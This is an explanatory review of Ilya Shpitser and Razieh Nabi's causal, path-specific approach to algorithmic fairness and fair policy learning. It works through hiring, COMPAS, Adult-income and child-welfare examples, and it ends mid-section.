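# Ilya Shpitser's causal approach to algorithmic fairness and fair policy learning

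## How discrimination came to be treated as a causal question, up to 2017

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when the predictions and decisions of statistical models treat people unjustly, and what to do about it. Much of the field compares rates, such as how often a model recommends hiring men and women, or how often it errs about each group. Ilya Shpitser, a causal inference researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and the computer scientist Razieh Nabi instead took a causal approach in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018). They define discrimination as the effect of a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, on an outcome along causal pathways that people judge impermissible.

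Most parts of that definition existed before 2017. The legal intuition came from a 1996 court opinion, and much of the mathematics came from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Shpitser completed a doctorate under Pearl in 2008, according to VideoLectures' profile *Ilya Shpitser*, and shared a student paper award in 2006 for work on when researchers can compute causal effects from data. Nabi's CV lists Shpitser as doctoral adviser.

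### Convictions, gender and a hiring rule

A rate describes what tends to go together, which can differ widely from a causal effect, or what would happen if someone intervened. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, borrows an example from the LessWrong forum: only fast sprinters win Olympic gold medals, but wearing a medal doesn't make anyone run faster.

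In this section, S is the sensitive attribute, Y is the outcome and X is the set of baseline features, such as age. The potential outcome Y(s) is the value Y would take if someone set S to s, possibly contrary to fact, and Y(s') is the potential outcome under a baseline value s'. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so researchers usually try to estimate the average difference, E[Y(s)] − E[Y(s')], where E is the mean over the population.

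Getting from data to that average takes assumptions, which researchers record in a causal graph: one node per variable, an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another, and no loops. The missing arrows matter most, since each one rules out a direct effect. A confounder is a common cause of S and Y, and it makes them move together even where S does nothing to Y. Suppose X covers all the confounders, so that among people with the same X the value of S carries no information about Y(s). Then the adjustment formula holds:

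P(Y(s) = y) = Σₓ P(Y = y | s, x) P(x)

The formula averages the outcome rate among people with S = s over the levels of X, weighting each level by its share of the whole population. An ordinary comparison of rates instead weights each level by its share of the people with S = s.

Nabi and Shpitser use a hypothetical hiring rule to show why the weights matter. Some US states prohibit discrimination based on past convictions, so S is a prior conviction, Y is being hired, and the confounder X is gender. Half the cohort is male.

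| | Share with a conviction | Hiring rate with a conviction | Hiring rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Women | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Almost everyone with a conviction is a man, and almost everyone without one is a woman. The observed hiring rates are therefore

- with a conviction: 0.99 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0595
- without: 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0515

The employer appears, if anything, to favor people with convictions slightly. Now imagine a trial that hands out convictions at random. Both groups would be half male, and the adjustment formula gives

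- with a conviction: 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035
- without: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

A conviction cuts the chance of getting a job by more than two thirds. The observed rates don't show this because the employer also prefers men, and nearly all the men have convictions. The 80 percent rule, a common yardstick in the US, flags a group whose selection rate falls below four fifths of another's. The observed rates pass, with a ratio of about 87 percent, but the rates under random assignment fail, at 28 percent.

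Comparing men with men and women with women would expose the rule in this example, and Nabi and Shpitser grant that this approach is tempting. They answer that researchers cannot measure every relevant feature, and that in more complicated graphs the right quantity is not a simple conditional rate. They acknowledge that the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are extreme, so the example shows that rates can mislead but not how often they do. The causal figures, 0.035 and 0.125, are correct because gender is, by assumption, the only confounder in the example. An analyst working with real data would have to defend that assumption.

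### A court's test and an experiment with names

Nabi and Shpitser treat gender as randomly assigned at conception, so there is no confounding and the observed difference in outcomes between men and women is the causal effect. But part of that effect may be unobjectionable. If gender influences which qualifications people acquire, and an employer looks only at qualifications, then gender affects hiring, but many people would still call the employer's rule fair.

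The standard historical case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, which *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* presents as a question about causal paths. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and analysts who accounted for choice of department found a small bias in favor of women. Observers concluded that the university had done no wrong, but this follows only if the causal path from gender to admission through choice of department is fair.

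The legal wording for this intuition comes from a short unsigned opinion of a US federal appeals court, available as FindLaw's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*. Cathy Carson, who was white, lost her job at the steel company through a white supervisor's decision, and another white employee replaced her. The trial court thought she could not claim race discrimination because her replacement was of the same race. The appeals judges disagreed, saying the central question in any such case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had remained the same." In their example, a firm keeps black workers who rank in the top quarter of its staff and white workers who rank in the top half. A black employee at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white employee with the same ranking would have kept, and hiring another black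 worker afterwards does not undo that discrimination. Carson still lost her case because there was not enough evidence that race was the real reason for the decision.

This is weak legal authority for a general definition, because it is one sentence in a case about one employee. The judges' illustration also holds the ranking fixed, an assumption that matters a great deal later. If supervisors had ranked black workers lower because of their race, a test that compares people of equal rank would miss that discrimination.

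Experiments with names on résumés rest on the same idea. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes, and the economists found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names. Because the names were random, qualifications cannot explain the gap, and the experiment can use the name as a proxy for race to test race's direct influence on the employer.

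### The natural direct effect

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, turned the court's sentence into mathematics. Let M be a mediator, a variable on a causal path between the sensitive attribute and the outcome; here it is the applicant's qualifications. Let s' be male and s female. The phrase "had the employee been of a different sex" sets S to s. The phrase "everything else the same" means that M keeps the value it had under s', which is M(s'). Together they give a nested counterfactual:

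Y(s, M(s'))

This is what the hiring outcome for a man would be if the employer treated his application as a woman's while his qualifications stayed the same. If it differs from Y(s') for some applicant, gender has a direct effect for that applicant. Pearl calls this condition "a direct literal translation of the court criterion."

The court asks about one person. Data speak mostly to averages, so the working quantity is the natural direct effect, the average change in the outcome when S changes but the mediators keep the values they would have had without the change:

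NDE = E[Y(s, M(s'))] − E[Y(s')]

The remainder, E[Y(s)] − E[Y(s, M(s'))], is the natural indirect effect, and the two add up to the total effect. Averaging over people loses information, because an employer who favors women for some posts and men for others can have an average direct effect of zero and still fail the court's test in every case. Counterfactual fairness, a rival proposal from 2017, is defined for individuals.

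The natural direct effect is called "natural" to distinguish it from the controlled direct effect, for which the analyst fixes M at one chosen value for everybody. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when under treatment, and the treatment works only together with aspirin. The treatment has a controlled direct effect if aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, but its natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without treatment. The résumé experiment is closer to the controlled kind, since the experimenters chose what the résumés contained. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a better résumé raised callbacks more for white-sounding names than for African-American-sounding ones, so the size of the direct effect depends on the qualifications the résumés list.

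The natural direct effect resolves this by using the qualifications people in the baseline group actually have. Under certain assumptions it equals an expression known as the mediation formula:

NDE = Σₓ,ₘ ( E[Y | s, m, x] − E[Y | s', m, x] ) P(m | s', x) P(x)

One compares women's and men's hiring rates at each level of qualifications and baseline features, then averages those gaps over men's qualifications. Both steps use only quantities available in ordinary data.

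The assumptions are stronger than those behind the adjustment formula. X must cover all the common causes of S, M and Y. Y(s, m) must also be independent of M(s') given X. For example, once X is known, the qualifications a person would have had as a man must not help predict how an employer would treat that person as a woman with qualifications m. Shpitser points out that nobody can test this independence, because one variable belongs to a world where S is s and the other to a world where S is s'. Analysts have to argue for it on substantive grounds or check how much their results change if it fails.

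Nabi and Shpitser use smoking to make it easier to interpret Y(s, M(s')), the outcome when a treatment is set to s but the mediator takes the value it would have had under s'. Smoking delivers both smoke and nicotine. If smoke acts on the mediator (lung cancer, say) and nicotine acts on health directly, then Y(s, M(s')) describes the health of a person who gets nicotine without smoke, as from a nicotine patch. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser later built a full theory on such splits in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), in which future randomized trials could test claims about mediation. Swapping names on résumés comes close to such a trial because it changes the part of race that an employer perceives from the résumé without changing the applicant's history.

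### From one arrow to many paths

A single direct arrow is often too coarse. Nabi and Shpitser take a construction firm that hires on the basis of, among other things, a test of physical strength. S is gender, M₁ the number of children an applicant has, M₂ the result of the strength test, and Y the hiring decision. Gender may affect both mediators, the number of children may affect the test result, and all three may affect the decision. Four paths run from gender to hiring:

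- S → Y, where the employer reacts to gender itself
- S → M₁ → Y, where the employer reacts to the number of children
- S → M₁ → M₂ → Y, where having children changes the test result
- S → M₂ → Y, where gender affects strength and strength affects hiring

The authors hold that gender should not directly influence the decision, and that women's careers should not suffer because they bear children. They accept the strength test because the work is physical, but would judge it differently for an accounting job. The data and the graph cannot settle which paths to allow, a choice the authors call a "domain specific issue." Zhang, Wu and Wu proposed a similar approach in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016), with separate measures for the direct path and for paths through proxies for the sensitive attribute.

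A path-specific effect is the average effect of S on the outcome transmitted only along a chosen set of paths. Its definition extends the nested counterfactual. Along the chosen paths every variable behaves as if S were s, and along all others as if S were s'. If the first three paths are the impermissible ones, the unfair effect at the construction firm is

E[Y(s, M₁(s), M₂(s', M₁(s)))] − E[Y(s')]

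The employer sees a woman, with the number of children she would have as a woman, but with the strength result of a man who had that many children. (The formula that Nabi and Shpitser attach to this example isolates S → M₂ → Y, the path their own prose accepts. The expression above follows the prose.)

### When no data can settle the effect

An effect is identified if it can be computed from the distribution of the observed data, given the assumed causal model. If it is not identified, a larger sample does not help, because two models that fit the data equally well can give different answers. Pearl noticed in 2001 that some path-specific effects are not identified even in graphs without hidden common causes, and he invited readers to find out which ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl did so in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005).

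A problem arises when a chosen path and an unchosen path share the stretch from S to a mediator and then separate. Suppose a regulator forbids the construction firm to react to an applicant's number of children but allows the effect of children on strength. M₁ then has to take two values at once: the number of children the applicant would have as a woman, for the path straight to the decision, and the number as a man, for the path through the test. Avin and colleagues call such a mediator a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

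Computing the effect now requires knowing how M(s) and M(s') are related within the same person. Avin and colleagues use two models of a binary S and a binary mediator M to prove that even perfect experiments cannot reveal this. Each model divides the population into equal thirds.

| | Model 1: M if S = 0, M if S = 1 | Model 2: M if S = 0, M if S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second third | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
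| Last third | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models, setting S to 0 gives M = 1 for two thirds of people, and setting S to 1 gives it for one third. Every experiment has the same result in both models. Yet S changes the mediator M for everyone in the first model and for only a third of people in the second.

This difference also affects the outcome. Suppose M affects Y both directly and through a second mediator that copies M, and Y is 1 if either route carries a 1 or a fair coin comes up 1. For the path-specific effect, one route carries the value M would have under S = 0, and the other carries its value under S = 1. In the first model, everyone has a 1 on one of the two routes, so Y is certain to be 1. In the second, the last third has 0 on both routes and depends on the coin, so the probability that Y is 1 is 5/6.

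In graphs without hidden common causes, a path-specific effect can be computed if and only if there is no recanting witness. The proof applies to models that do not restrict the form of the causal relationships. Avin and colleagues note that assuming linearity can make the effect computable even when there is a recanting witness. Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing paths that treat the shared mediator consistently. The unfair effect defined above does this, since M₁ takes its value under s on every path. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) builds on an effect with the same property and addresses the harder case in which researchers cannot observe the shared mediator.

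Shpitser extended the criterion in 2012 to graphs with hidden common causes. Variables linked by such causes form a district, which replaces the single witness in the criterion. The effect cannot be identified if S acts on one member of a district along a chosen path and on the same or another member along an unchosen one. In the construction example, Nabi and Shpitser draw a hidden common cause of the number of children and the hiring decision, so both belong to the same district. When the unfair set includes all three impermissible paths, S acts on that district only along chosen paths, and the effect is still identified. If someone objected only to the direct path and accepted that an employer might weigh the number of children, the corresponding effect could not be identified from the same data.

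## Fair Inference on Outcomes, 2017 to 2018

A model trained on an employer's past decisions will learn whatever discrimination those decisions contain, and deleting gender from the data does not help if other columns depend on gender. In a paper at the 2018 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Nabi and Shpitser proposed a way to remove such discrimination. An analyst estimates the effect of S on the outcome Y along the impermissible paths, then makes the smallest change to the statistical model of the data that eliminates this effect or brings it within set limits.

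### Who chooses the paths

The method requires someone to specify which paths are impermissible. Nabi and Shpitser call human intuition "the gold standard" for judging approaches to fairness. They reject any approach that gives counterintuitive answers in examples, as comparisons of rates did for the hypothetical hiring rule. Nabi adds in a 2021 doctoral dissertation, *Causal Inference Methods for Bias Correction in Data Analyses*, that choosing the paths requires input from policymakers, legal experts or the general public. The 2018 paper has no procedure for gathering that input or handling disagreement.

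Intuition works as a standard where people share it. In *Using Causal Reasoning To Guide Algorithms Toward a Fairer World*, a 2019 essay for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, Shpitser and Malinsky say their work so far dealt with features "whose unfairness rests on a broad ethical consensus." They doubt that a general definition of fairness is possible, since ethical principles conflict and so do intuitions. Two people with different lists of paths will get different corrections from the same data, but the lists make their disagreement specific. They can debate whether an employer may consider how many children an applicant has, which is easier than debating whether a model is fair overall.

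### The nearest fair world

Let p be the distribution of the observed data and g(p) the unfair effect, computed from p. The user sets a lower bound ε₁ and an upper bound ε₂ on the effect they will tolerate. Many distributions satisfy the bounds, including one in which nobody ever gets hired, so Nabi and Shpitser pick the closest to p and call it the "fair world," p*. With Malinsky, they wrote the definition out in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018). In the notation used here it is

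p* = the q that minimizes D(p‖q), subject to ε₁ ≤ g(q) ≤ ε₂

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log p(z) − Σ p(z) log q(z)

The sums are over all combinations z of the variables' values. The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows when q gives low probability to combinations that are likely under p.

In practice analysts have only a sample from p. The first sum in the divergence does not involve q, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the second sum. That sum is the average log-probability that q assigns to the data, which ordinary maximum likelihood estimation also maximizes. Nabi and Shpitser therefore approximate p* by constrained maximum likelihood. They choose the parameter values that make the sample most probable among those that keep the estimated effect within the bounds.

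The simplest case is a linear model in which only the direct path is unfair:

Y = w₀ + wₛS + wₘM + wₓX + noise

If S changes from 0 to 1 while M keeps the value it had under S = 0, every other term cancels and Y changes by wₛ, so the natural direct effect is wₛ. Setting both bounds to zero is equivalent to dropping S from the regression and fitting it again. The coefficient on M usually changes too, because S and M are correlated and the new coefficient includes some of the difference previously attributed to S.

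Most cases are harder. If a path through a mediator is also unfair, the constraint involves coefficients from several models, often nonlinearly, and standard software may fail to find the best solution. Nabi and Shpitser acknowledge this difficulty, and they later reduced it with Malinsky in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019).

### Predictions for new people

A new job applicant comes from the unfair world p, not the fair world p*. Nabi and Shpitser compare this to a known problem in machine learning, in which a model is applied to data from a different distribution than the one it was trained on. They use the applicant's observed values only for features whose distribution is the same in both worlds. The values the applicant would have had for the remaining features in the fair world are unknown, so they average over the possible values, weighted by their probability under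 p*.

What this discards depends on how the analyst estimates the effect. The mediation formula uses a model of Y and a model of M, so a direct application of it constrains both. The prediction for a new person is then

E*[Y | s, x] = Σₘ E*[Y | s, m, x] P*(m | s, x)

where the asterisks mark the constrained models. The person's own value of M does not appear.

In an invented example, an employer in the fair world hires 60 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified ones, regardless of sex, and half of the men and a quarter of the women are qualified. Averaging over qualifications gives every man a predicted chance of 40 percent and every woman 30 percent, so a qualified woman gets a lower prediction than an unqualified man. The direct effect of sex on hiring in the fair world is zero, but an individual's prediction depends on sex and ignores qualifications, which is hard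 to reconcile with the appeals court's test. Other estimators also constrain the model of S, so they require averaging over S too. If half the applicants are men, everyone then gets 35 percent.

In *Ilya Shpitser presents "Fair Inference on Outcomes"* (2019), an abstract for a talk at Harvard, Shpitser describes a guarantee that solving prediction problems on new cases yields a joint distribution that satisfies the fairness constraint. This guarantee applies to the distribution as a whole and is compatible with the result for the qualified woman. Nabi and Shpitser accept that they ignore known information about new people. They consider this unavoidable because using the information as effectively as possible makes the prediction discriminatory.

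The analyst must still choose how much of a new applicant's information to ignore. An analyst who constrains only the model of Y can use every feature, but the resulting fair distribution may lie further from p because the search had fewer parameters to adjust. Nabi and Shpitser left a principled way of making this choice to future work.

In *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu had taken the first option and changed only the probabilities of the decision given its direct causes. Nabi and Shpitser objected that this leaves new cases unmodified, so no guarantee can hold for them. This objection seems mistaken, because if only the model of the decision changes, the features have the same distribution in both worlds, and by Nabi and Shpitser's own reasoning there is nothing to average over. Zhang and colleagues also tested their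 predictions on records kept out of training, and the remaining direct and indirect effects were 0.023 and about 0.04, below their limit of 0.05.

### Effects that the data cannot settle

The method needs an identified effect, but in the construction example the hidden common cause prevents identification of the effect along the direct path alone. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar obstacle with recanting witnesses. Their algorithm deletes arrows into the decision until no path leads from the witness through a suspect attribute to the decision. They reasoned that a dataset's owner may want to ensure non-discrimination even when nobody can measure how much discrimination occurred.

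Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success." They argue that if the original graph describes the world, a repair inside a different graph cannot be expected to make real inferences fair. In areas such as predicting reoffending, they prefer "failure today and a better method tomorrow" to a false correction. Their argument is convincing when the aim is to measure past discrimination or predict an outcome that nobody controls, but weaker when the analyst controls the decision. A lender who stops using zip codes and everything that depends on them has removed the corresponding arrows in reality, although the lender also loses some legitimate information.

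Nabi and Shpitser prefer to measure the hidden common cause or a reliable proxy for it. If neither can be measured, an analyst can constrain a larger effect that is identified and includes the unfair path. At the construction firm, this could be the combined effect along all three impermissible paths. Constraining the larger effect limits the smaller one only if all the paths push in the same direction. If employers penalized women directly by ten points and favored mothers by ten points, the combined effect would be zero and the direct penalty would remain.

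The last resort is to bound the effect by computing the range of values compatible with the data. Miles and colleagues derived such bounds for the natural direct effect with a discrete mediator in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015). Nabi and Shpitser described the general problem as open.

Zhang's group later moved in this direction. In *PC-Fairness* (2019), Wu, Zhang and colleagues warn that the simplifying assumptions of earlier work, including their own, can severely damage predictive performance. Their alternative uses the fact that a binary outcome can respond to a binary cause in only four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as the cause, or the opposite. Any hidden variables matter only through how common each type of response is. A linear program then finds the smallest and largest effects that fit the data.

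The results vary widely. On artificial data without hidden common causes, the new method narrowed the bounds on a path-specific effect of 0.179 from −0.26 and 0.27 to 0.177 and 0.184. For effects within specific subgroups when there is a hidden common cause, all four intervals that Wu and colleagues report are one unit wide. One runs from −0.45 to 0.55, which is too wide to tell who is at a disadvantage.

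### Predicting reoffending in Broward County

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool, made by Northpointe, that US courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, gave ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, the scores of more than 11,000 people. ProPublica's dataset also covers their age, gender, race, prior convictions and whether they reoffended within two years.

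Nabi and Shpitser used the records of African-American and white defendants to predict reoffending, with race as S, prior convictions as M, and age and gender as X. They assumed for illustration that any effect of race through prior convictions is fair, so only the natural direct effect had to be removed. They measured this effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

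Without a constraint, the odds of reoffending for white defendants would have been 1.3 times as high had they been African-American. Nabi gives an interval of 1.01 to 1.45 for this ratio. To keep it between 0.95 and 1.05, the researchers used a method that samples many possible collections of small decision trees, and they rejected any collection that put the ratio outside that range.

| Model | Accuracy on test data |
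|---|---|
| No constraint | 67.8% |
| Direct effect kept between 0.95 and 1.05 | 66.4% |
| Race dropped | 64.0% |

The constraint lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and dropping race lowered it by 3.8. Nabi and Shpitser expected this, since dropping race discards an informative feature. But race does not look very informative here. In *COMPAS Analysis*, Plecko and Bareinboim estimate its direct effect on reoffending in the ProPublica data at 1.5 percentage points, plus or minus 1.8. Dropping a feature with such a small effect should not lower accuracy by nearly four points, unless the effect runs in opposite directions for different defendants. Nabi and Shpitser report no margins of error for the accuracies, so chance may explain part of the gap.

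The labels are another problem because, as Shpitser and Malinsky point out, recidivism data often record a new arrest, not a new conviction. If police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, residents there will be arrested more often for the same behavior, and an algorithm cannot determine whether the resulting pattern has a legitimate reason. Limiting the direct effect of race can remove some of this distortion. But heavier policing can lengthen criminal records, and the experiment treats the path through prior convictions as fair. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of how much the constraint worsens predictions, because a model that corrected for biased arrests would score worse against labels based on them.

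### What the 2.1 for Northpointe's score can measure

Nabi and Shpitser also tried to assess Northpointe's own scores. The formula is secret, so they built a substitute. They split the scores into two classes and trained a model to predict the class from prior convictions, age and gender, leaving out race because Northpointe's tool does not use it. They then estimated the direct effect of race in a broader model, constrained only to match the substitute when race is ignored. The effect had an odds ratio of 2.1, and they concluded that their "best guess" of Northpointe's model is "severely discriminatory."

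The substitute depends only on M and X, so changing S while holding M fixed gives an odds ratio of exactly 1. The odds ratio of 2.1 must therefore come from the broader model, in which outcomes may still differ by race among people with the same convictions, age and gender. At most, it measures a racial difference that those three features do not explain.

Some of that difference may come from the tool's other inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, report that COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire variables. Their data contained none of the 22 items on work, education and substance abuse that feed into the risk scores. One question is about how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage. If race affects the answers and the answers affect the score, this path becomes part of the direct effect in a graph that omits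 the answers. Whether the path is discriminatory depends on whether courts should use such questions.

For this reason, Rudin and colleagues consider reconstructions from ProPublica's limited features invalid. They instead subtracted the part of the score they could attribute to age and checked whether race helped predict the rest. Including race reduced their best model's error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesize that the score depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, though only Northpointe could confirm this.

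Plecko and Bareinboim used the actual scores and found a direct effect of 5.5 percentage points, about a third of the gap between the majority and minority groups. Northpointe's tool rated 35 percent of the majority group as likely to reoffend, so an increase of 5.5 points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3. Some racial difference remains after adjusting for recorded history, but it looks much smaller than an odds ratio of 2.1, and the missing questionnaire items could also explain it.

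### Income, marriage and a misleading model

The second experiment used the Adult dataset, which has records on 48,842 people, including whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. Nabi and Shpitser imagined a bank using predicted income to choose loan candidates. They judged the direct effect of sex on income unfair, along with any effect through marital status. Together these effects had an odds ratio of 3.16, meaning that a woman's odds of a high income would be more than three times as high if she were male and had the marital status she would have had as a man.

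Keeping this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 percent. About 76 percent of the people in the dataset have low incomes, so a model that predicted low income for everyone would be more accurate. But the drop reflects both the constraint and the averaging used to apply it. The unconstrained model used all the features, while the constrained one used only sex and baseline features such as age, and averaged over marital status, education, occupation and working hours. Zhang and colleagues also limited the direct effect of sex and the effect through marital status on Adult data, and kept about 80.5 percent accuracy. They used simplified variables and a different limit, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that averaging caused much of the loss.

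Dropping sex from the model left accuracy at 82 percent. Nabi and Shpitser reject this shortcut because it leaves the path from sex through marital status intact.

Their last experiment was a simulation in which they knew the true relationships. They generated 4,000 records with a direct effect of about 3 and aimed to bring it between −0.5 and 0.5. When they used the mediation formula with a wrong model of the outcome, the estimated effect was 2.7 and the constrained fit appeared to meet the target. They then checked that fit with an estimator that does not depend on the outcome model being right and found an effect of 3.07, so the constraint had removed none of the discrimination.

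This matters because machine learning practitioners usually choose the outcome model that predicts best, which may not be the correct one. Nabi and Shpitser recommend estimators that can still be reliable when the outcome model is wrong. One uses only the models of S and M, and another uses all three models and remains reliable if any two are correct. The models of S and M were correct by design in the simulation, but an analyst with real data would have to get them right.

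### Raising an effect instead of removing it

Nabi and Shpitser suggest that the same method could represent affirmative action. A university would choose valid paths from race to admission, such as those through academic merit or extracurricular activities, or even the direct path, and set a minimum effect along them. The fair world would be the distribution that meets this minimum while staying as close as possible to the observed one. Nabi and Shpitser expect some loss of predictive accuracy and did not test the idea.

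Shpitser and Malinsky use affirmative action as their example of conflicting intuitions. People may feel that applicants with higher scores should have a better chance of admission, but also that applicants who faced systematic disadvantage deserve compensation. The appeals court's test would treat any direct effect of race on admission as discrimination, while this proposal would allow a university to require such an effect.

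## Fair policies and better training methods, 2019 to 2024

Organizations usually want predictions so they can make decisions, and those decisions change what happens next. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser addressed this problem in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, presented at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning. A policy is a rule that maps the information available about a case to a decision. The authors look for a policy that produces good outcomes on average while keeping the unfair effects of S at zero.

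### Two kinds of bias at a child-welfare hotline

Their main example is a hotline for reports of child abuse. Screeners handle thousands of calls a year and use a risk score to decide whether to send a caseworker. S is race, M covers facts such as a parent's drug record or time in prison, and A is the decision to visit. The outcome Y combines whether the agency separates the child from the family and whether the child is later hospitalized.

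Retrospective bias comes from the records, for example if screeners used to investigate black families more readily. Prospective bias comes from the new policy, which can create a disparity that wasn't in the records if it uses race in the wrong way, so cleaning the data isn't enough to make the policy fair.

The authors allow race to affect the visit decision through M, since some of the facts in M may predict abuse. They rule out every other effect of race on that decision, and every effect of race on the outcome that does not pass through M.

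### Deciding without S and M

The agency cannot control how families respond to a visit, so the model of Y has to stay as it is. The authors also want to search freely among policies, which leaves only the models of S and M to constrain. They can do this because one estimator of the unfair effect needs no other models. It is the average over all records of

Y × [ 1(S = s) / P(s | x) × P(m | s', x) / P(m | s, x) − 1(S = s') / P(s' | x) ]

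where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term reweights people with S = s until their mediators look like those of people with S = s'. The second subtracts the average outcome under s'. Putting A in place of Y gives the unfair effect on the decision.

As in the 2018 method, the policy may not use a new case's own values of S and M. The authors adapt Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q(x, s, m, a), the expected outcome if the agency takes action a in a case with features x, s and m. This first step uses all the features, because past screeners reacted to M and M also affects the outcome. For a single decision, the second step averages over S and M in the fair world:

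Q*(x, a) = Σₛ,ₘ Q(x, s, m, a) p*(s, m | x)

The policy picks the action with the highest Q*. With several decisions, the method works backward from the last one. (The printed formula also weights each term by the probability of the current decision. That would bring back the confounding the authors warn about, so it is probably a slip in an index.)

The policy also has the same drawback as before. It cannot act on a family's record of violence, even where that record would be a legitimate reason for a visit. The paper's alternative to averaging replaces each case's S and M with random draws from the constrained models, which ignores the same information and adds randomness.

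### Does the guarantee cover any policy?

Under Theorem 2, the paper's central result, both unfair effects are zero in the distribution that combines the constrained models of S and M with any policy and any process that generates outcomes. The authors conclude that enacting their policies can "break the cycle of injustice."

The proof writes the unfair effect on the outcome as

Σₓ,ₘ ( E[Y | s, m, x] − E[Y | s', m, x] ) p*(m | s', x) p(x)

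and concludes that it is zero because the authors chose p* to make it zero. But they chose p* using the outcomes in the data, which resulted from the old decisions. A new policy π changes the expected outcome to Σₐ π(a | s, m, x) E[Y | a, s, m, x], and the proof keeps the old value.

An invented example shows the consequence. Two groups of equal size call the hotline, and M plays no role. The numbers are average child well-being on a ten-point scale.

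| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every family gets a visit | 8 | 6 |
| No family gets a visit | 4 | 6 |
| Half of each group gets a visit (the records) | 6 | 6 |

There is no unfair effect in the records, so the constraint changes nothing and p* equals p. The best policy on average is to visit everyone. Under that policy, group membership makes a difference of two points, but according to the theorem the difference is zero.

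The constraint may also be impossible to meet. If S shifts the outcome by the same amount at every value of m and x, the sum above equals that amount whatever p* is. The estimate can still be zero, because the constrained weights no longer fit the people in the sample.

The claim about decisions also fails for some policies. If a rule visits every family of one race and no others, race has a direct effect of 1 on the decision, whatever the models of S and M. The recommended policies avoid this when there is only one decision, because they ignore S and M and use only X, which S does not affect. They would do so even without the constraint. This protection is weaker with several decisions, because a later decision can depend on an earlier outcome that race influenced directly.

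These criticisms come from working through the proof, and there seems to be no published discussion of the step. Later work does treat fair outcomes as a harder goal than fair decisions. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision maker sets actions directly but influences outcomes only through those actions and people's responses. They therefore ask when a policy with fair outcomes exists. One exists in the hotline example, but it requires going back to visiting half of group 1, which lowers average well-being by one point.

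### What the fair policies cost

The authors tested their method on 5,000 artificial records with two decisions each. The unfair effect on the outcome was 1.918, and they limited it to between −0.1 and 0.1. They also tried value search, which looks for the best policy within a restricted class.

| Average outcome | Unconstrained policy | Fair policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 7.219 | 6.104 |
| Value search | 7.622 | 6.272 |

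The decisions in the data gave an average of 4.82, so the fair policies kept a little over half of the possible improvement. In a simpler test with one decision, fair Q-learning kept about four fifths. The authors do not report measuring the unfair effects under the new policies, though they could have done so to check Theorem 2 because they had generated the data themselves.

They also applied Q-learning to 5,278 people in the COMPAS data, treating a risk score of 7 or more as a decision to detain someone before trial. By that definition courts detained 28.9 percent. The data contain no measure of utility, so the authors invented one:

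Y = (1 − A) × (−θR + 1 − R) − A

Detention (A = 1) is worth −1. Release is worth 1 if the person does not reoffend (R = 0) and −θ if they do (R = 1). Release is therefore better when the probability of reoffending is below 2/(1 + θ), which is two thirds at θ = 2 and one half at θ = 3. For θ between 2 and 3, both the fair and the unconstrained policy would detain fewer people than the courts did. For θ above 3, both would detain more. The authors stress that the results depend heavily on the choice of θ.

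For most values of θ, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in detention without closing it. The authors say that also constraining the effect of race through prior convictions would narrow it further. But under their method the policy sees neither race nor convictions, so it could treat the groups differently only through age and gender. Either those two features explain the remaining gap, or the experiment used more information than the method allows.

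### Planning for the world as it is

Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, object that the 2019 method plans in a "projection" of the real process, with the unfair information removed. The method relies on imagined changes to S and does not account for what the available actions can achieve. The hotline example supports this objection, since families respond to visits in the real world and not in p*.

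They split the expected outcome into three parts:

E[Y | a, s, x] = f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x)

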